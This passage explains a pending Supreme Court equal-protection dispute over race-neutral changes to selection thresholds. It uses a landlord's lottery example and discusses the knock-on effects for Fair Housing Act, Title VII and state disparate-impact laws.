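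The dispute is partly about which comparison to use, and the same question arises in the leasing example. Suppose the landlord has 500 flats and fills them by lottery from the approved applicants. Under the current income test, group A makes up 400 of the 700 people approved and gets about 286 flats. Under the tenant's-share rule, it makes up 420 of 810 and gets about 259. Group A gets over 25 fewer flats than under the current test, but it still gets more than half of them while making up half of the applicants. Its claim would end there under the lower courts' approach, but under the parents' approach a court could examine why the landlord made the change.

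The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments, so a ruling wouldn't directly cover a private landlord or shop. But courts look for intent in similar ways under the Fair Housing Act and Title VII, and a public housing authority that used a leasing agent would be covered directly. If the parents win, more challenges to neutral changes will get past the first stage, although the challengers will still have to prove intent. A deployer could then use the record of its search for a less discriminatory alternative to show that it dropped a requirement that did nothing for the business. Challengers could use the same record to show that it tried one threshold after another until the racial totals looked right.

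If the district wins, a neutral change would be fairly safe as long as each group's share of successful applicants was still at least as large as its share of all applicants. The Court will probably rule by the summer of 2027. It hasn't agreed to consider whether disparate impact law is constitutional. If it takes up that question in a later case and accepts the Office's argument, New Jersey and Illinois could lose their laws too, because the Fourteenth Amendment applies to the states directly.
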